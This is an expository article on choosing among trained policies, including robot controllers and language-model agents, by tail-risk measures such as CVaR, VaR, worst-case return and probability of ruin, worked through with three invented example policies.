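# Choosing among trained policies by their worst outcomes

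## How a policy is chosen from its rollouts

Policy selection means choosing which of several trained decision rules to deploy. A robotics group may have a dozen controllers from training runs with different settings, or a company may have twenty-five candidate sets of instructions for one language model. The developers test each candidate, score its results and deploy the one with the best score.

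The score used to choose a policy is usually an average over its rollouts. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) observes that people tend to pick a language model's instructions by their average result on test questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the mean success rate as the dominant measure for AI agents, often a single number from a single run. Other criteria measure bad outcomes instead. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst few percent of runs. An evaluator can also score a policy by its single worst run, by its probability of ruin (an unrecoverable outcome below a threshold fixed in advance), or by its maximum drawdown (the largest fall of a running total from its peak).

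### Rollouts and returns

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what the system does next. It may be a robot controller, a trading rule, or a language model together with its instructions and tools. The policy stays fixed from one test run to the next. A rollout is one complete run, during which the policy collects rewards, which are positive or negative numbers assigned to what happens. A warehouse robot might earn a point for each parcel it shelves and lose fifty for tipping over the shelf. Lonza (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Python*, defines the return as a function of the rewards in a rollout, in the simplest case their sum. A higher return is better.

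The same policy can produce different returns on the same task, because the environment varies and the policy may act partly at random. The variation is often large. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a computer-use agent built on GPT-5 that tried each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. For roughly four tasks in ten, a single rollout could therefore have ended in either success or failure.

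A policy has a return distribution rather than a single return. The distribution lists the possible returns with the probability of each. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) builds a theory of learning on this distribution instead of the expected value. The manual of GNU Backgammon, a free backgammon program, illustrates the idea with an urn that holds an enormous number of balls, each marked with the result of one possible game. Nobody can count them all, so the player shakes the urn, draws 100 and uses their proportions to estimate the proportions in the urn.

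The manual cautions that the program plays its rollouts against itself, and those games may not resemble games between other players. Similarly, a robot's rollouts in a tidy laboratory sample only the conditions in that laboratory. The statistical guarantees from Zollo and colleagues require test cases from the same distribution that the system will meet in use, unless the evaluator corrects for the difference.

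### Three policies

Three invented policies will serve as the running example, with ruin defined as any return below −10.

| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (99%) or −50 (1%) | 9.4 | 5.97 | 1% |
| B | 8 or 9 (50% each) | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| C | 18 or 0 (50% each) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0% |

The mean weights each return by its probability, so A's is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−50) = 9.4. The standard deviation measures how far returns typically lie from the mean. The α-quantile is the smallest return x for which at least a share α of rollouts have returns of x or less. The 5% quantile is 8 for B and 0 for C. For A it is 10, because failures make up only the lowest 1% of its returns and the 5% mark falls among the ordinary runs.

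An evaluator who can't see this table estimates each policy's mean by averaging the returns from n rollouts. The typical error of this estimate is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the returns divided by √n, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. With 100 rollouts each, the standard error is 0.60 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.90 for C. A's true mean is only 0.4 higher than C's, so C would have the higher average in about one such test in three. For the gap between A and C to be twice the standard error of the difference between their averages, the evaluator needs about 2,900 rollouts of each policy.

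Real test budgets are much smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which covers robot hands and how to test them, cites a team that runs 50 hardware rollouts and 200 simulated ones per task, policy and condition, numbers the team chose arbitrarily. By its own calculation, an evaluator needs about 100 real rollouts to estimate one success rate to within ten percentage points. With 20 tests per policy and an 18-point gap in success rate, there is still a more than one-in-ten chance that the policy that looks worse is actually better.

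The evaluator must also estimate the standard error from the same rollouts, and that estimate can be badly wrong. If a batch from A happens to contain no failures, every return is 10, so the observed spread and the estimated standard error are both zero. The bootstrap, a common resampling method, has the same problem. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a comparison of robot policies, uses it by drawing 10,000 new batches from the observed outcomes and measuring how much the average varies. If all the observed outcomes are the same, every new batch has the same average.

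For plain success rates, a Wilson interval reflects the uncertainty of a small sample even when every trial succeeds. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates 95% Wilson intervals for ten trials, and the interval for ten successes runs from 72% to 100%.

The formula also assumes that rollouts are independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which industrial robots work through a series of jobs without a reset, each job starts from whatever state the earlier jobs left behind. Counting jobs as separate observations would understate the uncertainty, so each whole run has to count as one observation unless the analysis models the dependence between jobs.

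### Selection as a procedure

Selecting a policy requires a finite set of candidates, a test budget, a rule that turns each candidate's rollouts into a score, and a rule for choosing the winner. Statisticians study this problem as best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, with each candidate as an arm and each rollout as one pull.

*A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) describes two versions of the problem. In the fixed-budget version, the evaluator has n pulls to divide among the arms and tries to minimize the chance of choosing the wrong one. In the fixed-confidence version, the evaluator sets a tolerable chance of error and tries to reach it in as few pulls as possible. Only the final choice counts in both versions, whereas every pull counts in the related problem of regret minimization, as when a doctor learns which treatment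 works by treating real patients.

A policy's score in this framework can be any function of its return distribution, usually the mean but also a quantile or CVaR. Since the true distribution is unknown, the evaluator computes the function on the observed rollouts as if they were the full distribution, which gives a plug-in estimate. Tan and colleagues found much less work on risk-based scores than on the mean, and the only risk measures they found in use were quantiles and CVaR. Since then, Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, have studied entropic value-at-risk, a related tail measure, for returns between 0 and 1. They prove that their method's expected number of pulls approaches the theoretical minimum as the permitted error shrinks.

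An evaluator can also use a tail measure as a filter. Zollo and colleagues give the example of an organization that wants a helpful chatbot without toxic replies. Pairing each of five sets of instructions with each of five sample exchanges gives it 25 candidates. It keeps only those for which it can show, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of replies score below 0.05 on a toxicity scale, then picks the one with the highest average helpfulness. If no candidate passes the filter, the procedure returns no winner, whereas a plain ranking always returns one.

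The way an evaluator records rollouts can hide bad outcomes before any score is computed. Many robot tests log only success or failure. If any return above 5 counts as a success, A succeeds 99% of the time, B always and C half the time, and C's harmless 0 and A's −50 are both recorded as failures. A finer scale also speeds up ordinary comparisons. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that its sequential test, which stops once the evidence suffices, separated policies faster on graded task progress than on success alone.

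When running every candidate is impractical, the evaluator has to estimate returns from data logged under another policy. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) describes the usual method, which is to rank candidates by their estimated mean return, or by a lower confidence bound on it, and deploy the top few. The paper objects that the right ranking depends on what the practitioner cares about. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) found that the preferred selection method also changed with the number of real rollouts available, and that choosing at random which candidates to run was sometimes as good as any other method.

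### Selecting is not training

The large literature on training policies to be cautious is easy to confuse with this subject because it uses the same measures. Training methods adjust the policy itself, for example by penalizing bad outcomes or capping the average of the worst ones. Selection only chooses among policies that are already trained, so if every candidate ruins its owner one time in a hundred, the selected policy will too.

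When training ends, a policy trained for caution is one more candidate and still has to be judged by its rollouts, because the aim of the training does not guarantee the result. The experiments in *BCPPO* (2026) produced 175 policies in simulated control tasks, with a limit on the average cost of unsafe behaviour. Of these, 18 met the limit on average, and would have passed a check of the average alone, but the cost of their worst runs exceeded it.

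*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that evaluators can accurately forecast its worst performance on many tasks from its performance on a few. The aim is to make the worst outcomes predictable, whether or not they improve.

### The criterion decides the winner

Suppose the evaluator knows the three distributions exactly, so there is no testing error. Ranking by the mean puts A first, with 9.4 against 9.0 for C and 8.5 for B. If the evaluator instead rejects any policy whose chance of ruin exceeds 0.1% and takes the best mean among the rest, A is excluded and C wins. Ranking by CVaR over the worst 5% of rollouts puts B first, because its tail averages 8, against 0 for C and −2 for A. More data could not settle which policy is best, because the three rules differ in what the evaluator wants to avoid.

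Over many rollouts, the mean predicts the total, so a policy with a higher mean is worth more as long as good runs can make up for bad ones. In A's mean, five ordinary runs offset one −50, but after a ruinous run there are no later runs to offset the loss.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that averaging can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%, which is almost exactly A's profile. For this reason they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. Their safety score is still a kind of average, since it multiplies the rate of violations by their mean severity. A 4% rate of low-severity violations (weight 0.25) scores the same as a 1% rate of the most severe ones (weight 1), so catching a policy like A requires looking at rate and severity separately.

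Choosing by the tail is difficult because rare failures may not appear in the rollouts. There is a 37% chance that 100 rollouts of A contain no failure, and an evaluator would then usually choose A under any of the three criteria. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that policies with similar mean returns can differ sharply in their rare failures. They add that the test budget often limits how well anyone can measure those failures in language-model workflows, where each run takes several model calls.

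The other difficulty is the loss of expected return. A ruins its owner in about ten of every thousand rollouts. Switching to C prevents all ten and gives up 400 points of expected return. Switching to B prevents the same ten but gives up 900 points, and the only benefit of giving up the extra 500 is avoiding C's zeros, which were never ruinous.

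## Conditional value-at-risk as a selection score

The tail averages that rank B ahead of C and A are conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) values. Computing them requires some care at the edge of the tail, where many rollouts can have the same return.

### Value-at-risk and the tail average

Value-at-risk (VaR) at tail level α is the α-quantile of the returns, so the 5% VaR is 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C. Banks report it as a loss, with the sign reversed. CVaR is the average return over the worst α share of rollouts. In finance it is also called expected shortfall or tail VaR.

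When returns vary continuously, CVaR is simply the average of all returns at or below the VaR. This shortcut fails when many rollouts end exactly at the VaR, as A's do. A's 5% VaR is 10, and A never returns more than 10, so the average of everything at or below the VaR is A's overall mean, 9.4. Averaging only the returns strictly below the VaR gives −50, which describes the worst 1%. The worst 5% of A's rollouts consist of the 1% that fail and another 4% that are ordinary:

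CVaR = (0.01 × (−50) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −0.1 / 0.05 = −2.

*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) gives a general formula for this correction. It sums all returns at or below the VaR, weighted by their probabilities, subtracts the VaR times the probability in excess of α, and divides the result by α. For A, the sum is 9.4 and the excess is 10 × (1 − 0.05) = 9.5, so the result is (9.4 − 9.5) / 0.05 = −2 again.

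When conditional value-at-risk is estimated from a batch of rollouts, the tail may not contain a whole number of them. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give an example with six equally likely outcomes and a tail of 5/12, which is two and a half outcomes. They weight the two worst outcomes 2/5 each and the third worst 1/5. With 50 rollouts and α = 5%, the tail is also two and a half rollouts, so the third-worst return gets half the weight of each of the two worst. Acerbi and Tasche instead round down and average the two worst returns, which makes little difference in large samples.

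### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

CVaR is also the result of a small maximization:

CVaR_α = max over q of { q − E[(q − R)+] / α }.

Here R is the return, q is a trial cutoff, and (q − R)+ is the shortfall, the amount by which a rollout's return falls below q, or zero if it doesn't. Rockafellar and Uryasev developed the approach for choosing portfolios in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete distributions. Both papers state the formula for losses, where it is a minimum. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) uses the version for returns.

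Raising q by a small amount d increases the first term by d. It also increases the shortfall of every rollout already below q by d, so the subtracted term grows by d × P(R < q) / α. The expression therefore rises while less than a share α of rollouts lies below q and falls once more than that share does, which puts its maximum at the α-quantile, the VaR. At that point, all the shortfall comes from the worst α share of rollouts, so subtracting that share's average shortfall from q gives its average return.

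For the three policies at α = 5%, dividing by α means multiplying the expected shortfall by 20.

| Policy | Trial cutoff q | Expected shortfall | q − 20 × shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| A | 0 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | −10 |
| A | 10 | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 | **−2** |
| A | 11 | 0.01 × 61 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.6 | −21 |
| B | 8 | 0 | **8** |
| B | 9 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | **0** |
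| C | 18 | 0.5 × 18 = 9 | −162 |

Someone choosing among a dozen finished policies could skip the maximization and sort the returns, but the formula still helps in interpreting the score. With q fixed, the score is an ordinary average in which each point by which a return falls below q counts twenty times, and any amount above q counts for nothing. An evaluator who fixes q before the test can therefore treat the score like any other mean. Its true value cannot exceed the policy's CVaR but may be well below it, as with A's score of −10 at q = 0.

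### What VaR leaves out

Ranking by 5% VaR would put A first, though it is the only one of the three policies that can ruin its owner. If A's failures were a hundred times worse, with a return of −5,000 instead of −50, its mean would drop to −40.1 and its CVaR to −992, but its VaR would still be 10.

Acerbi and Tasche trace this to what VaR measures, which is the least a portfolio loses in its worst cases. For returns, VaR is the best result among the worst 5% of rollouts. Requiring VaR to be above a threshold therefore limits how often returns fall below it, which engineers call a chance constraint. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but unsuitable where bad outcomes differ in severity.

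Sarykalin and colleagues also see an advantage in VaR not depending on the far tail. If the model of extreme losses is poor, a measure that depends on those losses inherits the model's errors, and VaR may then perform better on new data. They illustrate the disadvantage with the "naked" option, a financial contract with a very small chance of an enormous loss that VaR may miss entirely.

Which argument applies to a set of policies depends on what caused the extreme returns. VaR ignores them, which is appropriate when a simulator occasionally crashes and logs −50 for a run that was going well, but not when the robot really did tip over the shelf, because the test was supposed to find such events.

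### Coherence

The standard theoretical objection to VaR comes from *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which sets out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have and calls measures with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone explain the properties by imagining an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to cover the costs it might cause, and the size of the deposit is the robot's risk. For returns, the deposit corresponds to the CVaR with its sign reversed.

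- **Monotonicity:** if one robot car costs no more than another in any weather, the agency may not demand a larger deposit for it.
- **Translation invariance:** a fixed fee added to every run raises the deposit by exactly that fee.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the deposit, so a change of currency makes no difference.
- **Subadditivity:** the deposit for two robots operating together is at most the sum of their separate deposits, because a good run by one can offset a bad run by the other.

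Monotonicity alone rules out the common risk penalty of subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. Suppose one policy always returns 8 and another returns 8 or 18 with equal probability. The second policy never does worse, but its mean is 13 and its standard deviation is 5, so under the mean minus two standard deviations it scores 3 while the first policy scores 8.

VaR has every property except subadditivity. Policy A shows the failure when several robots run it independently and their owner adds up the returns. One robot has a 5% VaR of 10. With five robots, the chance that at least one fails is 4.9%, just under the tail level, so the fleet's VaR is 50. Adding a sixth robot raises that chance to 5.9%. The fleet's VaR then drops to 0, the total when five robots earn 10 each and one loses 50, even though the added robot has a VaR of 10 on its own. CVaR is subadditive,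 and pooling improves it here. The fleet of six has a 5% CVaR of about −1.8, compared with −12 for the sum of the six robots' separate CVaRs.

Opinions differ on how much it matters that VaR is not coherent. Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call an incoherent measure a measure of risk, and compare using one to reading the temperature off a barometer. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey of tail measures in planning and control, acknowledges this but holds that each measure suits some tasks. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

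VaR's lack of subadditivity is a weaker objection in policy selection than in banking. Acerbi and Tasche defend subadditivity with two examples. A regulator who checks each branch of a bank needs to know that the whole bank is safe, and an investor who searches over blends of assets needs a risk surface without false minima. An evaluator choosing one of a dozen finished policies doesn't blend them, so subadditivity matters only if the chosen policy will run in many copies or on several tasks whose returns add up. But VaR also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond its threshold are, and that matters in every case.

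Coherence also doesn't single out CVaR, since the mean and the worst case are coherent too. Majumdar and Pavone add two requirements, but all three measures meet them. Pooling must bring no benefit when two robots always do badly together, and robots with the same distribution of costs must get the same deposit. The second requirement lets an evaluator score a policy from its return distribution alone.

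### The choice of α

At α = 100%, CVaR is the mean. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible return. The tail level α therefore sets how cautious the ranking is, and changing it can change which policy ranks first.

| Tail level α | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −50 | 8 | 0 | B |
| 5% | −2 | 8 | 0 | B |
| 10% | 4 | 8 | 0 | B |
| 30% | 8 | 8 | 0 | A and B tie |
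| 50% | 8.8 | 8 | 0 | A |
| 100% | 9.4 | 8.5 | 9.0 | A |

For α of at least 1%, A's CVaR is 10 − 0.6/α, which exceeds B's once α passes 30%. C doesn't have the highest CVaR at any α, so no α selects the same policy as capping the chance of ruin and then taking the best mean.

Small changes in α have a limited effect on CVaR. Moving from 1% to 1.1% raises A's CVaR from −50 to about −44.5, while its VaR jumps from −50 to 10. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* makes the same comparison for discrete distributions, where CVaR changes continuously with α but VaR can jump. The ranking can still flip when α crosses a value where two policies tie, as A and B do at 30%.

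In the table, a wide tail also dilutes rare failures. At α = 5%, four of every five rollouts in A's tail are ordinary ones that return 10. CVaR reflects the full severity of A's failures only when α is no larger than their frequency, which the evaluator usually doesn't know in advance. But a smaller α leaves fewer rollouts to average, so the estimate is less certain. Because an evaluator who chooses α after seeing the results could make either A or B win, it is better to fix α before the test.

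The evaluator can also avoid relying on a single level. Sarykalin and colleagues suggest a mixed CVaR, which gives different weights to different parts of the distribution, for cases where the model of the extreme tail may be wrong. The simplest mixture combines the mean with the CVaR at one level. If that level is 5%, B scores higher than A once the CVaR gets more than about 8% of the weight, so even an evaluator who cares mostly about the average could choose B.

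### When CVaR ranks like the mean

Many policies reach the same top result in nearly every run, such as a completed task or a correct answer. Suppose a policy reaches its top return M with probability at least 1 − α. The best 1 − α share of its rollouts then all return M, and the rest make up the tail. The mean is the weighted average of the two parts:

mean = (1 − α) × M + α × CVaR_α.

Solving for CVaR gives

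CVaR_α = M − (M − mean) / α.

For A at 5%, this is 10 − 0.6/0.05 = −2, as before. Bourigault and colleagues prove the same relation for policies whose chance of missing the top return is below α. Among such policies with the same top return M, only the mean varies in the formula, so CVaR ranks them exactly as the mean does.

The four policies below return 10 except when they fail, and they have the same mean.

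| Failure | Mean | 5% CVaR | 0.1% CVaR | Chance of ruin (below −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of −2 | 9.4 | −2 | −2 | 0% |
| 1% chance of −50 | 9.4 | −2 | −50 | 1% |
| 0.1% chance of −590 | 9.4 | −2 | −590 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% chance of −5,990 | 9.4 | −2 | −590 | 0.01% |

The 5% CVaR gives the same score to a policy with a 1% chance of losing 60 points and one with a 0.1% chance of losing 600, because their average losses are equal. It also gives that score to a policy that loses 12 points in one run out of twenty and never has a ruinous loss. Lowering α to 0.1% separates these three policies, but the one that can lose 600 points would still tie with a policy whose losses are proportionally rarer and larger. Any fixed α has the same problem with failures rarer than α. An evaluator who cares about the difference has to count the ruinous runs directly or set α below the frequency of the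 failures that matter.

Even in this regime, CVaR and the mean can rank policies differently when their top returns differ. At α = 5%, CVaR equals 20 × mean − 19 × M, where M is the top return. If two policies have the same mean, the one with the higher top return has the lower CVaR, because it must lose more in its bad runs to have the same mean.

If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, a policy that succeeds 98% of the time has a 5% CVaR of 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. Policies that succeed 95%, 90%, or 60% of the time all have a 5% CVaR of 0, because their worst 5% of rollouts are all failures. With pass-or-fail scores, CVaR either ranks policies in the same order as success rate or ties them, so it adds nothing unless the evaluator also records how bad each failure was.

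Bourigault and colleagues found both situations when they estimated the 10% CVaR of language-model workflows. On numerical questions about financial reports, the test queries most useful for estimating the tail were typically also the most useful for estimating the mean. On a multiple-choice exam where failures were more frequent, the two sets of queries differed, and sampling aimed at the tail helped in most of the settings where the difference was large.

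### Agreement at every tail level

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose α can check whether one policy's CVaR is at least as high as another's at every level above 0% and up to 100%. Economists call this second-order stochastic dominance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) proposes it as a basis for choosing between language models.

Second-order dominance is equivalent to a condition on shortfalls. For every threshold, the dominating policy falls short by no more on average than its rival. Nitsure and colleagues, following earlier work by Ogryczak and Ruszczynski, interpret second-order dominance to mean that every risk-averse agent prefers the dominating policy. A risk-averse agent always prefers more, but values each additional point less than the one before. First-order dominance is stricter. It compares quantiles instead of CVaR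 at every level, and everyone who prefers more to less prefers the dominating policy, whether or not they are risk-averse.

Suppose a fourth policy, D, returns 17 or 0 with equal probability. Its mean is 8.5, the same as B's, but its CVaR is lower than B's at every level below 100%. B therefore dominates D in the second-order sense, and no risk-averse owner would choose D over B. B doesn't dominate D in the first-order sense, because the better half of D's runs return 17 and the better half of B's return only 9, so a risk-seeking owner might reasonably choose D.

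Dominance does not rank A, B and C, however, because the order of each pair by CVaR depends on the level. B has a higher CVaR than A below 30% and a lower one above it. C has a higher CVaR than A only below 6%. B has a higher CVaR than C until about 94%, above which C's is higher because of its higher mean.

Often neither of two policies dominates the other, because a dominant policy must be at least as good at both ends of the scale. At α = 100% the comparison is between means, and as α approaches zero it is between worst returns. Neither policy dominates when the one with the better mean has the worse worst case, which is the situation that leads an evaluator to consider tail criteria. Dominance can still shorten the list, since the evaluator can discard policies like D without choosing a tail level and then has to choose α only for the remaining candidates.

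With finite data, dominance at every level is also hard to establish, so Nitsure and colleagues use a relaxed version that tolerates some violations. For each policy, they draw a curve of α × CVaR_α as α runs from 0% to 100%. The violation ratio is the share of the squared distance between two policies' curves that comes from levels where the supposedly dominating policy is behind. To rank several policies, they average each policy's violation ratios against all its rivals and place the lowest average first.

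The relaxed version always produces a ranking, but it ranks A first when applied to the exact distributions of A, B and C. A's violation ratio is about 0.13 against B and below 0.001 against C. Multiplying CVaR by α shrinks the differences at small tail levels, where A's failures show. A policy that fails catastrophically in one run out of a hundred can therefore "almost" dominate one that never fails. Averaging over all tail levels removes the need to choose α, but only by giving the extreme tail very little weight.

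### Choosing once, before deployment

CVaR can also be inconsistent over time, an objection raised in the literature on training cautious policies. Keramati and colleagues note that the best action for CVaR in a given state can depend on the rewards already collected. After a lucky start, a run may be certain to end above the cutoff, so gambling from then on does not affect the CVaR computed at the outset. Recomputing CVaR from that point would favor caution, so the plan that was best at the start is no longer best.

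Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) write in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* that risk over several periods differs from risk over one partly because information arrives along the way. *Risk-Aware Robotics* describes dynamic risk measures, which account for risks that change over time.

This conflict can arise only when there are at least two decisions, one at the start and one later. An evaluator who selects a finished policy decides once, between fixed return distributions. If an operator will be able to stop the robot midway or switch it to another policy, the rollouts should include the operator's rule for doing so, so that the return distribution describes the whole system that will run.

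## Worst case and probability of ruin

As the tail level shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the lowest return a policy can produce. People call this the worst case, but they also use that name for the worst observed return, which is the lowest return in a test, and the worst-group average, which is the lowest of several averages, each covering one condition or group of users.

### The worst observed return

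As a policy is tested more, its worst observed return can only fall or stay the same. A's worst observed return is −50 if any rollout in the batch fails and 10 otherwise, so its expected value depends on the batch size.

| Rollouts of A | Chance of at least one failure | Expected worst observed return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.3 |
| 50 | 39% | −13.7 |
| 100 | 63% | −28.0 |
| 500 | 99% | −49.6 |

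B's worst observed return is almost always 8 after ten rollouts. Nine times out of ten, an evaluator who runs A ten times and B a hundred times will see a worst return of 10 for A and 8 for B, and choose A. With 500 rollouts of each, the same evaluator would choose B 99% of the time. Unequal testing favors the policy with the fewest rollouts, which is often the newest candidate, since a policy already in service has had more chances to fail.

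A deployed model usually handles far more queries than any test includes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated for each query the probability that a language model would respond with a particular harmful behavior, and tracked the largest such probability among n queries. This maximum grew with n regularly enough that they could extrapolate from at most 1,000 test queries to as many as 90,000. A model can therefore look safe in a small test and fail in deployment even if neither the model nor the kind of query changes.

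A fair comparison of worst returns uses the same number of rollouts, n, for each policy. If policy A has 500 rollouts and policy B has 100, the evaluator can draw many random batches of 100 from A's and average their lowest returns. Another option is to fix a threshold and estimate the chance that at least one of n runs falls beyond it. If a share F of runs stays within the threshold, that chance is 1 − Fⁿ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests this kind of forecast on 7,725 paraphrased queries. Estimates from 30% of them reliably approximated the risk in the other 70% at different thresholds.

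### The worst possible return

The worst possible return doesn't depend on the size of the test. It is −50 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first. But this ranking works only because the three distributions are known and have different minimums. Most real candidates for a job can fail in the same way. Any walking robot might fall, and any software agent with write access might delete the wrong files.

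Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid whose task was to stay standing. They counted a catastrophic failure whenever its head dropped below a fixed height. One of their trained agents fell about once in 110,000 episodes, but its worst possible outcome is the same as that of an agent that falls in half its episodes.

The worst observed return can also produce ties, but among policies that haven't failed yet. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of ordinary random testing, 36 had never fallen, so the test could not rank those 36.

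The worst possible return is useful when an engineer can prove different limits for different candidates. A speed limiter, for example, may rule out the most violent collisions for one robot but not for another. Rollouts alone can't establish such a limit, because the next one could be worse than any seen so far.

### The worst-group average

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) defines worst-group accuracy as a model's lowest accuracy on any group in the data. For policies, average return replaces accuracy. Suppose that 2% of rollouts are on wet floors, where A tips over half the time, and that A never fails on dry floors. A then averages 10 on dry floors and −20 on wet ones. If B and C each have the same average on both floors, the worst-group averages are −20 for A, 8.5 for B and 9.0 for C, so C ranks first.

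Averaging returns within each group avoids the ties. If engineers improve A so that it tips over in only one wet run out of ten, its worst possible return is still −50, but its wet-floor average rises from −20 to 4.

The result depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. If the groups were shelf colors, which have nothing to do with A's failures, A would average 9.4 in every group and win. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in terms of returns, the worst-group average is never lower than CVaR at a tail level equal to the smallest group's share of the data. For A, the 2% CVaR equals the wet-floor average of −20 because the wet runs include every failure.

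Zhai and colleagues also compared selection rules on finished models that classified hair color in photographs. They measured accuracy on 16 overlapping groups defined by features such as sex and age. Among models from ordinary training, choosing by average accuracy gave 95.7% on average and 45.8% on the worst group. Choosing by worst-group accuracy lowered the average to 95.0% and raised the worst group to 53.9%. Choosing by CVaR at a 20% tail level, without group labels, gave 44.8% on the worst group. CVaR bounds worst-group performance, but the model with the best CVaR need not have the best worst-group accuracy.

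The gap can be much larger. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) compares rules for when to stop training, which amounts to choosing among saved versions of one model. Stopping by average accuracy gave a version with 0% accuracy on the worst group, while stopping by known worst-group accuracy gave one with about 51%. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) measures such gaps with a ratio it calls the "price of unawareness", which is the worst-group accuracy of the model chosen with group labels divided by that of the model chosen by average accuracy. The ratio is about 1.18 for the hair-color models.

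The result of selecting by worst-group accuracy still depends on the candidates. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tried 21 settings of a training method that made no use of groups and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. On the test data, that setting had an average accuracy of 89.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 18.5%.

Small groups are also hard to measure. In 100 ordinary rollouts, A would meet about two wet floors, with a 13% chance of meeting none. The evaluator can fix this by running a set number of rollouts in each condition. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) uses a bound under which the error in a group's estimated loss depends on the number of samples from that group, not on the total.

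With many groups, the lowest observed average may be low only by chance. Suppose the evaluator runs C ten times in each of 20 conditions, and C's true average is 9 in all of them. The expected value of the lowest of the 20 observed averages is about 3.8. For B, it is about 8.2, so B will usually look better even though C is better in every condition.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging over several of the worst groups instead of relying on one. They report that averaging improved final worst-group accuracy when there were many groups. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) also gives weight to several poorly performing groups, partly because the worst group in the validation data may not resemble the worst group in later use.

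### Probability of ruin

The probability of ruin is the chance that a policy crosses a fixed threshold beyond which it can't recover. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, sets the threshold at the wealth below which an investor must drastically change how they live or operate, as in bankruptcy. For the humanoid, the threshold is the head height that counts as a fall.

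A policy may cross the line in the middle of a rollout, and the final return may not show it. If a trading agent overdraws its account at noon and would have been in profit by evening, the final return looks healthy, but the bank may have closed the account at noon. The evaluator should therefore log each crossing as it happens. (Falls measured from a running peak instead of a fixed line belong to maximum drawdown.)

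The line can also apply to a whole deployment. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies a decision-maker with a limited budget, for whom ruin means that the budget ever runs out. For A, where each failure is ruinous, the chance of at least one ruin in 100 independent rollouts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A limit on the probability of ruin means little without the number of rollouts it covers. A risk of 0.1% per rollout becomes 9.5% over 100 independent rollouts and 63% over 1,000. To keep the risk over 100 rollouts below 1%, the risk per rollout has to be at most about 0.01%.

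The calculation assumes that rollouts fail independently. Suppose that A fails only in warehouses with permanently wet floors, that one warehouse in ten has them, and that A tips over there in one rollout out of ten. The average failure rate is still 1% per rollout, but the chance of ruin over 100 rollouts in a randomly chosen warehouse is about 10%. After 1,000 rollouts it is still about 10%, because the other 90% of warehouses are safe. An evaluator who tests in only one randomly chosen warehouse will miss the problem at least nine times out of ten.

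Differences between tasks can also raise the risk. When each query i has its own failure probability pᵢ, Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If A works through a fixed list of 100 shelves and always tips over the same one, its average failure rate is 1% but its chance of ruin is 100%. Over 100 rollouts, a 1% average failure rate can give any chance of ruin from 1% to 100%, with the minimum occurring when the rollouts either all fail together or all succeed.

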